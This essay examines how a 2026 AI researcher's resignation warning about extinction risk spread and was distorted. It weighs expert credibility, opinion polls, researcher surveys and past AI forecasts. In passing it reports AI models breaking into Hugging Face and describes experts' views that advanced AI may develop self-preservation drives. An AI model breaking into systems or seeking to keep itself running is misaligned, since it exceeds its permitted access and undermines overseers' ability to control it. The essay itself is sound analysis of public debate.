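Most people heard about only part of what Hinton said on *Newsnight*. He called the estimate not unreasonable, then added, "but nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." The presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god," according to Philip Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) quotes Hinton in full. The Next Web reported only the first half of his remark, as did Ball, a science writer who opposes the extinction story and whose case the second half could have helped.

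The estimate's source and date also changed in retellings. Samrat X and Sharma attribute the 10% estimate to Coxon's thread, which contains no probability. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, 2030, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. paddo summarises Hubinger as putting extinction at over 10% "this decade", which brings the date forward by about six years. These writers could have made these mistakes honestly, because two alarming statements appeared close together and people remembered them as one.

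Institutions whose job is accuracy also altered the message. SMC Spain, which helps journalists find reliable scientific sources, told its readers that several chief executives had called for a "halt" to the development of AI. In the essay it linked to, however, Dario Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. It created an entry for Coxon's resignation, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), with a summary written by AI, although no AI system had done anything in this case. Anyone who counts the monitor's entries to find out whether AI is becoming more dangerous will therefore count Coxon's warning as evidence that the warning is correct.

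### How politicians, executives and the public responded

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was promising legislation to pause AI development. Lichtenberg reported that a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Others tried to calm fears, including Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who said that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" and that the free market and cooperation with government could reduce the dangers. David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, demanded that Anthropic pause its planned sale of shares until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

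Amodei said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." On 12 September he published his essay, which argued that companies should slow down how fast they improve their models. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed it. Both Amodei and Coxon want AI to advance more slowly, but Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei proposed that Anthropic keep building at a pace it would set for itself. paddo overstated this difference by saying that Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis and prescribed the opposite treatment. Still, readers who saw only that Amodei agreed with Coxon could easily have missed the difference.

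Coxon's thread mainly gave existing proposals a much larger audience. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence the week before the thread, according to the Wall Street Journal's story. Two days before it, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for extreme caution and a coordinated slowdown. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had also signed July's letter on pacing.

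The polls can't show how far he changed public opinion. Fear of extinction was common long before he resigned. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told Yahoo News and YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Eight months later, only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled by The Argument, an American magazine, thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Fear had probably not halved. The two polls asked different people different questions, and someone may think that AI will "destroy humanity" without expecting everybody to die. In March 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

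*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that just 6% of registered voters in the poll named AI as one of their two top issues, and that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. If the thread changed anything, it more likely changed how much people thought about the danger than how many believed in it.

The only comparison that covers both earlier years and September 2026 shows a partisan split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Most of the rise among liberals could have happened at any time in those three years. The split suggests that warnings from prominent scientists and executives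 over that period persuaded some parts of the public but not others.

### Why this warning spread

Several people, most of them better known than Coxon, had already said much the same. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". His warning got about a million views.

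Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the audience had become more receptive to warnings about AI by September 2026. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. During 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. People outside the industry began to think that AI might affect them. Lambert adds that "fear sells" because it is the simplest story and people can't look away from it. He believes that Coxon meant well and that nobody, including Coxon, expected the thread to spread so far. He considers the newspaper exclusive ordinary publicity, and he suspects, without proof, that Coxon also told campaign groups in advance and asked them to share the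 thread.

Lichtenberg points to a more mundane grievance about data centres. When Hinton left Google in 2023, hardly anyone was protesting against them. By September 2026, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about rising electricity bills. People who already resent the AI industry over their power bills are probably more willing to believe that it is also risking human lives.

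The public mood can't be the whole explanation. In the same week that Sharma resigned, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published a post called "Something Big Is Happening", which The Independent said had been seen 73 million times. Shumer had no inside knowledge of Anthropic's safety work, yet he got about seventy times as much attention as Sharma from the same public, either because his post suited the audience better or because he was lucky.

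Luck may matter a great deal in which claims spread. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a belief that comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Each person who repeats it makes the next person more likely to do so. In a related process, the information cascade, people sensibly copy one another. If two diners ahead of you choose the same restaurant, you may follow them even though your guidebook recommends the one next door. The people behind you then see three diners there but don't know what your guidebook recommended. A small accident at the beginning, such as who happened to be online, can therefore determine which claim spreads. Lichtenberg stresses that this works equally well for true and false claims, so 150 million views don't make Coxon's warning any more credible than Sharma's.

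### What the endorsements added

paddo gives most of the credit for the thread's reach to the replies. Earlier resignations had met with silence from the people in charge. This time senior colleagues who still worked at the company said publicly that the man who had left was right. This is plausible, but the replies came so quickly that nobody can separate their effect from that of the thread itself. Shumer's post reached 73 million views without any comparable confirmation.

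Coxon had claimed to know what people at AI companies believe, and Hubinger, Marks and Benton had first-hand knowledge of this. Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. After these endorsements, it was no longer reasonable to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee with unusual opinions. Their replies made it much more likely that many people at Anthropic really do fear extinction, but added no new reason to think that extinction is coming.

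Readers should not count Hubinger, Marks and Benton as three independent opinions, because they work for the same company, where they presumably discuss the same arguments. Three engineers who separately inspect a bridge and find it unsafe provide far stronger evidence than one, but if two of them have only read the first one's report, they add hardly anything. Lambert thinks a "religious energy" distorts how people in the leading laboratories, above all at Anthropic, judge technical progress, although he grants that many of them have forecast AI's abilities better than he has. Hinton is more independent because he no longer works in the industry, but he offered no calculation of his own.

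Hubinger also supplied a number, which the thread had lacked. A percentage is easy to repeat and sounds like a measurement. Axios observed that inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while most people hear it like an aircraft safety figure, and nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Aircraft failure rates come from counting flights and crashes, whereas Hubinger was reporting how worried he is. That is useful to know about someone in his position, and he clearly labelled the estimate as personal, but headline writers can easily drop the label to save space.

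### Who gains from a warning

Everyone who spread Coxon's warning had something to gain from it. The Wall Street Journal got an exclusive, and other outlets got a story that readers could not ignore. Reporters also had little time to examine a claim that was already widespread. Ball complains that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best, so few asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. Reassurance and indignation attract readers too, and Ball's own article appeared under the promise that we are all going to die, but not from AI.

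Talk of danger can both help and hurt Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of up to two trillion dollars and had emphasised responsible development to prospective investors, so such talk could make it look like the careful supplier. But it also invites regulation and lawsuits and may scare investors away, as Sacks's demand showed.

Campaign groups need attention, donations and votes in legislatures, and some choose their arguments by testing them. The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI policy in the summer of 2026. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that citing the warnings of Musk, Altman and Amodei was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. This gives campaigners a reason to look for messengers whom conservatives trust, whatever those messengers know about AI. Respondents supported all six proposed policies whether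 or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that campaigners may not need to frighten anyone to win support for regulation.

People who oppose regulation also have ways to amplify their claims, and amplification on either side can be artificial. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies, found a news site consisting almost entirely of articles written by AI. He traced it to a public relations agency whose clients include Targeted Victory, a right-wing consulting firm. Targeted Victory has connections to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns for the AI industry. These links do not prove that the fund ordered the articles.

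Critics made a similar charge against Coxon. In *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, published on the conservative site RedState, Smith (2026) wrote that a public relations firm was involved, although Coxon had denied having outside help. If so, he misled people about his publicity, which would be a fair reason to trust him less. But it would not affect what Hubinger, Marks and Benton said about their own beliefs.

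Individual researchers who speak out can gain fame, invitations and a clear conscience, but they can also lose friends, money and a career. Coxon says that he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and that "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still has some financial interest because he owns shares in OpenAI, though calling for a ban on improving the company's products seems unlikely to make them more valuable. Sceptics can also gain by speaking out, and some of the most prominent have written books against AI hype.

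### Are extinction warnings marketing?

Many critics go further and say that companies promote the fear of extinction to sell AI. Ball argues that the industry has imposed the story on everyone else and cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand. In this myth, the danger flatters the men, since only a special genius could make something that threatens the whole species. Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, told journalists at a briefing, "There is marketing, there is distraction and there is an attempt to shirk responsibility". SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) describes the briefing. His claim about distraction is a separate one, which researchers have tested in experiments.

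Timnit Gebru says the open letters that billionaires and researchers publish every few years contain a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the good guys control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. She told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI*, that companies were already stepping up this rhetoric because they had share sales coming and wanted defence contracts.

The critics are right that executives have a financial motive to warn about their own technology. An executive who says that a technology could end the world, and that his company is the one careful enough to build it, gives people a strong reason to invest in his company. Coxon describes the same reasoning at Anthropic, where people believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must build it first. He treats this belief as sincere, and it is part of the reason he left.

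The charge fits other warners badly. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the whole industry. People outside computing share this concern. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Lina Khan, who put the risk at perhaps 15% in 2023. As head of the US Federal Trade Commission, she spent much of her time fighting large technology companies and had no reason to help them sell anything.

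Ball's history is also weaker than his account of journalism. He names the philosopher Bostrom and the physicist Hawking as earlier sources of the extinction story, and neither was selling AI. The idea was already circulating, so the industry did not need to impose it, though it has brought the idea to a larger audience. Gebru recalls asking Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change, and he answered that climate change would not kill everyone but AI could. Neither OpenAI nor any of its rivals had a chatbot to sell then, so her recollection is better evidence that Musk was sincere than that he was advertising.

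Gebru's explanation has another problem. She says the companies talked up the danger because they were about to sell shares, and then that they are using the danger as an excuse not to sell them. Both could be true at different times. But if the theory predicts both a share sale and its cancellation, neither outcome is evidence for it.

The companies' official statements are a better test of whether they use fear as marketing. If Anthropic were using fear of extinction to sell Claude, its official statements should be at least as frightening as those of its staff. But the spokesperson who responded to Coxon cited enormous benefits, unprecedented risks and "some of the strongest safeguards" in the industry. The line about killing all humans came from Hubinger's own account, along with an admission that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which seems unlikely to attract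 prospective shareholders. A company could deliberately leave the frightening claims to its employees, but a critic who believes Anthropic did this would need evidence that someone there arranged it.

López de Mántaras argues that attributing human capabilities to language models makes them seem more autonomous and powerful than they are, which leads investors and customers to overestimate the technology. People who warn about superintelligence do this as readily as salespeople, and even those who are sincere can unintentionally advertise for a company.

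At the same briefing, Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre in Santiago de Compostela, left motives aside. He said there is currently no basis for claiming that we are on the brink of an existential risk, although AI has become capable and autonomous enough for cybersecurity to be a serious concern. Hubinger or Hinton could answer this argument with evidence about what AI systems can do, but neither can prove his sincerity to a determined cynic.

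## Who counts as an expert on superintelligence

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so a scientist who makes claims about one has to reason from something else, such as today's AI systems, past technologies or a philosophical argument. It therefore helps to ask what a speaker knows before asking whether the speaker is an expert.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Take the claim that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. To support it, someone would have to know how current systems work, how fast they will improve, how governments and the public will respond, and how to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. No profession trains people in all four. Roughly, this is how much each of four professions knows by training:

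| | How current AI works | How fast it will improve | How society will respond | How likely an unprecedented event is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | A lot, at least in one specialism | Something, and more from inside a leading company | Little | Little |
| Physicist | Little | Little | Little | The mathematics of probability, but no special data |
| Linguist | Something, on language | Little | Something, for those who study how people use the technology | Little |
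| Professional forecaster | Little | Something, from trends | Something, from past cases | A lot about the next year or two, but unproven on extinction |

People can learn about subjects outside their training, and they can judge some arguments without any special training. Hawking learned nothing about AI from his work on black holes, but anyone can assess his comparison of people to ants in the way of a dam.

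Knowing "how AI works" is also a narrower qualification than it sounds. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech and generate text, and someone who builds one kind may know little about another. This is a good reason to ask what an "AI expert" has worked on, but it doesn't disqualify people like Hubinger, whose job is to study the language models that the current warnings are about.

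Forecasters have the most relevant training for the last column. "Superforecasters" are people who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, where they answer many questions and soon learn which answers were wrong. They can't get that feedback on forecasts of human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the risks of this century. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Three years later the institute checked 38 short-term questions from the tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and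 specialists had done about equally well, so their accuracy on these questions gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Philip Ball (2026) objects that Hubinger's 10% estimate seems "plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work". But the estimate is a degree of belief, like a juror's confidence that the defendant did it, and doesn't have to come from counting anything. People who state a degree of belief should still be able to give their reasons.

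### How a layperson can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a layperson who can't follow the technical arguments can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He listed five kinds of evidence that the layperson can use.

1. The experts' arguments. Someone who can't judge the arguments directly can still notice that one expert answers objections while the other ignores them. This is weak evidence, because a quick debater may be wrong.
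2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Credentials, and the opinions of people qualified to judge the experts.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. The experts' track records.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Most people can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but they can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. People can also check forecasts about the steps toward superintelligence, such as what AI will be able to do next year. But they can't confirm a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true.

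Goldman also showed that agreement among experts counts for less than people expect. Suppose that after listening to one expert you think a claim is 25% likely, which means odds of 1 to 3. If a second expert agrees, you multiply the odds by the chance that she would agree if the claim were true, divided by the chance that she would agree if it were false. If those chances are 80% and 40%, the odds double to 2 to 3, and the claim is now 40% likely. But if she accepts whatever the first expert tells her, both chances are 100%, and you should still think the claim is 25% likely, no matter how many others agree for the same reason.

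### Experts outside their own field

Nathan Ballantyne, another philosopher, wrote in 2019 about what he called "epistemic trespassing", when experts pass judgement on questions in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then insisted, against the medical evidence, that large doses of vitamin C could treat serious diseases. Ballantyne thinks trespassers are often overconfident because they don't know enough about the other field to recognise their own mistakes. He does not want experts to stay silent about everything outside their speciality, since many important questions belong to several fields. A trespasser's skills may also work in the new field, but the trespasser has to show that they do.

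Ball makes a similar complaint about two of AI's Nobel laureates. He writes that Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness leave cognitive scientists "with their heads in their hands", and that drug developers are just as unhappy with Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. A Nobel Prize shows that someone did outstanding work, usually long ago and on a narrow problem.

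Superintelligence spans several fields, so almost everyone who discusses it goes beyond their expertise at some point. Hubinger, who helps build AI and warns about its dangers, is within his expertise when he says that nobody has a plan for aligning a superintelligence, since he would be among the first to know of one. He goes beyond it when he puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, because that number also depends on politics, how rivals behave and how a machine could physically kill eight billion people. He does well on credentials by Goldman's tests, but agreement from his own colleagues adds little, for the reason given above. Most of the coverage focused on his extinction estimate rather than the lack of an alignment plan, on which he is an authority.

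Emily Bender, who dismisses the danger, "doesn’t consider herself an AI researcher", according to a profile in TIME, and is first and foremost a linguist. She has worked on language technology for many years, which makes her far better placed than Hawking was. Her expertise applies directly when she argues that fluent text is poor evidence of a mind behind it, because readers supply much of the meaning themselves. In the same profile she says that no one can expect a machine-learning system "to learn stuff that’s not in its training data", and that anyone who does is "expecting magic". That claim is about machine learning, which is not her main field. It is a fair warning about facts a model has never seen, but it would be a poor guide to what models can work out.

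*What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), published in Bender's newsletter in September, offers reassurance to anxious readers. It describes a subculture in the industry that "fervently believes they are building a machine god". This may be a fair description of some people, but it is not evidence of whether their machines are dangerous.

A critic can defeat an argument for extinction with less knowledge than a builder needs to make one. Such an argument has several steps, and refuting any one of them defeats it, so the critic only has to be an expert on that step. But defeating an argument only removes a reason to believe its conclusion. A critic who goes on to say that there is no danger is making a forecast, and needs all four kinds of knowledge, as the builder does.

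### Are the builders the best judges?

Bernie Sanders told *Newsnight* that when experts warn of extinction, you would have to be a "moron" not to listen. Ball and Bender object to the presumption that the people who build AI know best. Ball's September article ran under the claim that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more", and in October Ball quoted Bender, who had lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

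Ball's best evidence is Coxon's answer on CNN when asked how AI could lead to extinction. Coxon pointed to the break-in by OpenAI's models, which had been in the news for weeks, and Ball remarks that he could have told that story himself with no inside knowledge. This is a good objection to treating Coxon as a witness to something hidden, but a weaker one to the industry as a whole. Calling people who build AI "less reliable" goes too far, because although they may well exaggerate its importance, they also see its failures and progress before anyone else.

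Josh Marshall, an American political journalist, doubts that either side can inform him. In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, he describes reading a report on AI risk from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the US government. He found its recommendations sensible, especially the one that public institutions take part in the decisions. But the footnotes led overwhelmingly to Bostrom, Yudkowsky, two other philosophers who write about existential risk, and the institutes around them. Marshall already distrusted these writers, whose values he finds questionable and whose thinking he calls sloppy. He accepts that the danger may be real, but he doesn't know whom to believe about it.

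Marshall has noticed the problem in Goldman's arithmetic. A reader who hears the same warning from Bostrom and then from RAND may count two authorities, although RAND's report may add little of its own. But citing a small group is not suspicious in itself, because until recently few other people had written about the subject. Marshall also judges the authors more than their arguments. It would be more useful to follow a few of the footnotes and see whether they lead to an experiment, to an argument or only to another citation.

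Critics of the builders are usually told that outsiders lack access to the strongest systems, and this objection has some merit. The model that refuted Erdős's 1946 conjecture in May was internal to OpenAI, so a professor who judged AI by the public chatbots that month would have underestimated it. Outsiders do sometimes get access, as METR did when it measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model by 8 May. An organisation that can test unreleased models without selling them is about as close to a reliable narrator as Marshall is likely to find. But access helps only with the first two kinds of knowledge, and gives an engineer no special insight into what Congress will do.

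### Financial stakes

A forum commenter replying to a post called *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that nobody takes tobacco executives very seriously on the safety of tobacco, or cryptocurrency executives on the future of cryptocurrency. The commenter asks why anyone should listen to the heads of AI companies on when AGI will arrive, and thinks they almost have to name early dates for the sake of their investors.

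Goldman's arithmetic applies here too. If an executive would make the same claim whether or not it was true, hearing it should not change anyone's mind. "Our technology will soon transform the world" is close to such a claim. But the comparison with tobacco fails for warnings, because tobacco executives told the public for decades that their product was safe. A company that admits it doesn't know how to stop its product from killing people speaks against its own interest, and courts have long given extra weight to such statements.

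Most warnings from AI companies combine a claim about how powerful the technology is with an admission that they have no solution. Bender called the warnings "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", in a BBC article that the Tech Policy Lab summarises in *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) discusses them alongside the fact that technology executives are getting "incredibly rich". A listener can accept these points and still judge the claim and the admission separately. The claim about power serves the company and needs independent evidence, while the admission is more credible because it comes from the company.

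Sceptics and researchers also have stakes, as LeCun does in his company. The first item on Bender, Hanna and Muldowney's reading list is Bender and Hanna's own book. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both also pay for work on reducing AI risk, funded the largest survey of AI researchers, which found widespread concern about extinction. A speaker's interests matter most when listeners have only the speaker's word. Good Judgment, a firm that sells forecasts by superforecasters, had an obvious interest when it objected to a survey summary suggesting that they were "bullish" about AI overtaking them. But its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) compares the summary with the full report, and anybody can repeat the comparison.

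### What surveys of experts have found

A survey avoids having to choose one expert by asking many. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote to 193 fellows of the main scientific society for AI, and 80 of them (41%) replied. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. In his article, *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Undark repeated the phrase without the figures.

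Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, and Stuart Russell answered Etzioni with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that he had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. They were right, because a fellow who expected it in 2045 and was terrified of it would have ticked "more than 25 years", and Etzioni would have counted them as unworried.

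Later researchers did ask about danger, and the answers varied. In 2019, the median estimate among 524 machine-learning researchers was a 2% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. The response rate for the 2022 survey was only about 5%.

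The largest survey, from October 2023, is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. It covers 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. The researchers paid participants and revealed little about the topic in advance, so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to take part. They found no sign that bias in who responded had changed the results much, but the views of the 85% who did not take part are unknown.

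#### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another group the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, even though the two questions describe nearly the same event, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

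Part of the gap may come from what participants read first. Those asked about occupations had just considered specific workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, and had tried to think of the last job machines would take over. The form of the answer also mattered within the question about tasks. Participants asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away on average, while those asked for the chance by each of several fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. A newspaper could report either figure accurately, but its readers would get very different impressions depending on which it chose.

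Neither question is about superintelligence. The survey question that came closest asked how likely AI was to become *vastly* better than humans at all professions after machines had matched people at every task. The median answer was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Most of these researchers therefore did not expect the rapid leap that many warnings describe, though they took it seriously.

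#### "Experts give a 5% chance of extinction"

This headline fairly reports the survey's median answer of 5%, but it is a poor summary of what the researchers believe. While 38% of participants gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, many others gave almost no chance. Participants were also told to assume that machines would one day do every task better than people, so someone who doubts that this will ever happen could answer 5% and still believe that the real chance is lower.

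The word "extinction" is also too narrow. Grace and colleagues gave extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Three other questions asked about it more directly, but they also included any "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which people might survive. One version covered such an outcome from AI advances of any kind, and 47% of those asked put its probability at 10% or more. Another covered only cases where people could not control advanced AI, which cannot be more likely. Yet 51% of those asked put that at 10% or more, with a median of 10%. The answers clearly don't look like careful calculations, although different groups answered the two versions and the gap is small enough to be chance.

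Only about 10% of participants said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, though those who had thought more about the risks tended to be more worried. Grace and colleagues stress that the participants are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They also cite a Forecasting Research Institute study in which college graduates' answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million. Researchers may be less easily swayed by the way a question is asked, but an answer of 5% still isn't a measurement of the risk.

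The survey does show that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers. More than half gave it, or something equally bad, at least a 5% chance, however the question was asked. But 55% thought that people's worries about AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers apparently believe that the danger is serious and that the public fears the wrong thing.

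#### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) studied the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses, about 10%. The responses fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that people could always switch it off and that others overstate the risks. The rest saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. Despite this split, 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

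Field claims that the least worried experts knew least about AI safety. He asked experts about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Since 37% knew it at least a little, at least 37% had heard of it. Experts who knew the idea better also tended to disagree that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

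Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. It is just as plausible that people who are already worried read more about safety because they have more reason to. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded him. He also had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and their opinions barely changed. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, a good explanation should have helped more, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test. The worried experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each side could question the other's expertise.

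#### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most recent forecasts for AGI, with a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The forecasts come from a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters whom the institute polls regularly. For the April and May 2026 poll, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

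Panellists gave those dates on the assumption that most of the panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI existed. They had first estimated the chance of this happening, and their median estimate was 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts were giving AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and a 50% chance only several years later. A footnote in the same post defines AGI differently, by "top human performance" instead of the 90th percentile. The post reports no response rate and no question about extinction.

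These dates are far later than the two or three years that Hassabis now expects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, found that the vast majority of forecasts "fall far short" of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. It also found that each expert's own uncertainty was about as large as the disagreement between experts, so a median date leaves out much of the uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and AI did so the year after the report. The panel gave its dates for AGI before the summer's mathematical breakthroughs, and many members may have changed their minds since.

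### What an open letter can show

An open letter is weaker evidence of expert opinion than a survey, even one with a 15% response rate. Grace and colleagues know how many people they contacted, whereas a letter lists only the people who agreed to sign. Five Nobel laureates signed the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, but there is no way to tell from the list how many others read it and disagreed. Most of the signatories have no expertise in any of the four kinds of knowledge, so their signatures are evidence of public support, which the letter was partly about, but not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous.

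Signatories also may agree on a text for different reasons. Someone may have signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 because they thought extinction was likely, or because they thought a 1% chance of it was worth some effort to prevent. Many probably read the same few authors before signing, and if so, the thousandth signature adds as little evidence as the thousandth follower in Goldman's argument.

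Hinton and Bengio's signatures on the 2023 statement were enough to show that some AI scientists feared extinction. Before then, a sceptic could suggest that only outsiders such as Hawking and Musk did. To show how common the fear is among scientists, organisers could publish how many they approached and how many declined.

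## How past predictions have turned out

Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence of expertise. People have been forecasting AI for almost seventy years and have made large mistakes in both directions. From the 1950s to the 1970s, eminent researchers expected human-level machines far too soon. Since 2022, forecasters have more often underestimated AI, at least its performance on tests and in mathematics.

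| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times on the perceptron, 1958 | The US Navy expects a machine that walks, talks and is conscious | None | The machine learned to classify simple images |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed, and still untrue in 2026 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average human | 1973 to 1978 | Missed |
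| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Missed in 2021; radiologists still in demand in 2025 |
| Gary Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Progress sped up |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance that AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | End of 2025 | AI reached the gold standard in July 2025 |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |

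### Promises of human-level machines

The perceptron was an early neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its internal connections. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, invented it with funding from the US Navy. In July 1958 the New York Times reported that the Navy expected the device to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Reporters had seen a large IBM computer learn, after fifty attempts, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

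The same article predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly into another language. Neural networks descended from Rosenblatt's now do all of this. The article misled readers mainly about how long this would take and how much a demonstration with marked cards proved.

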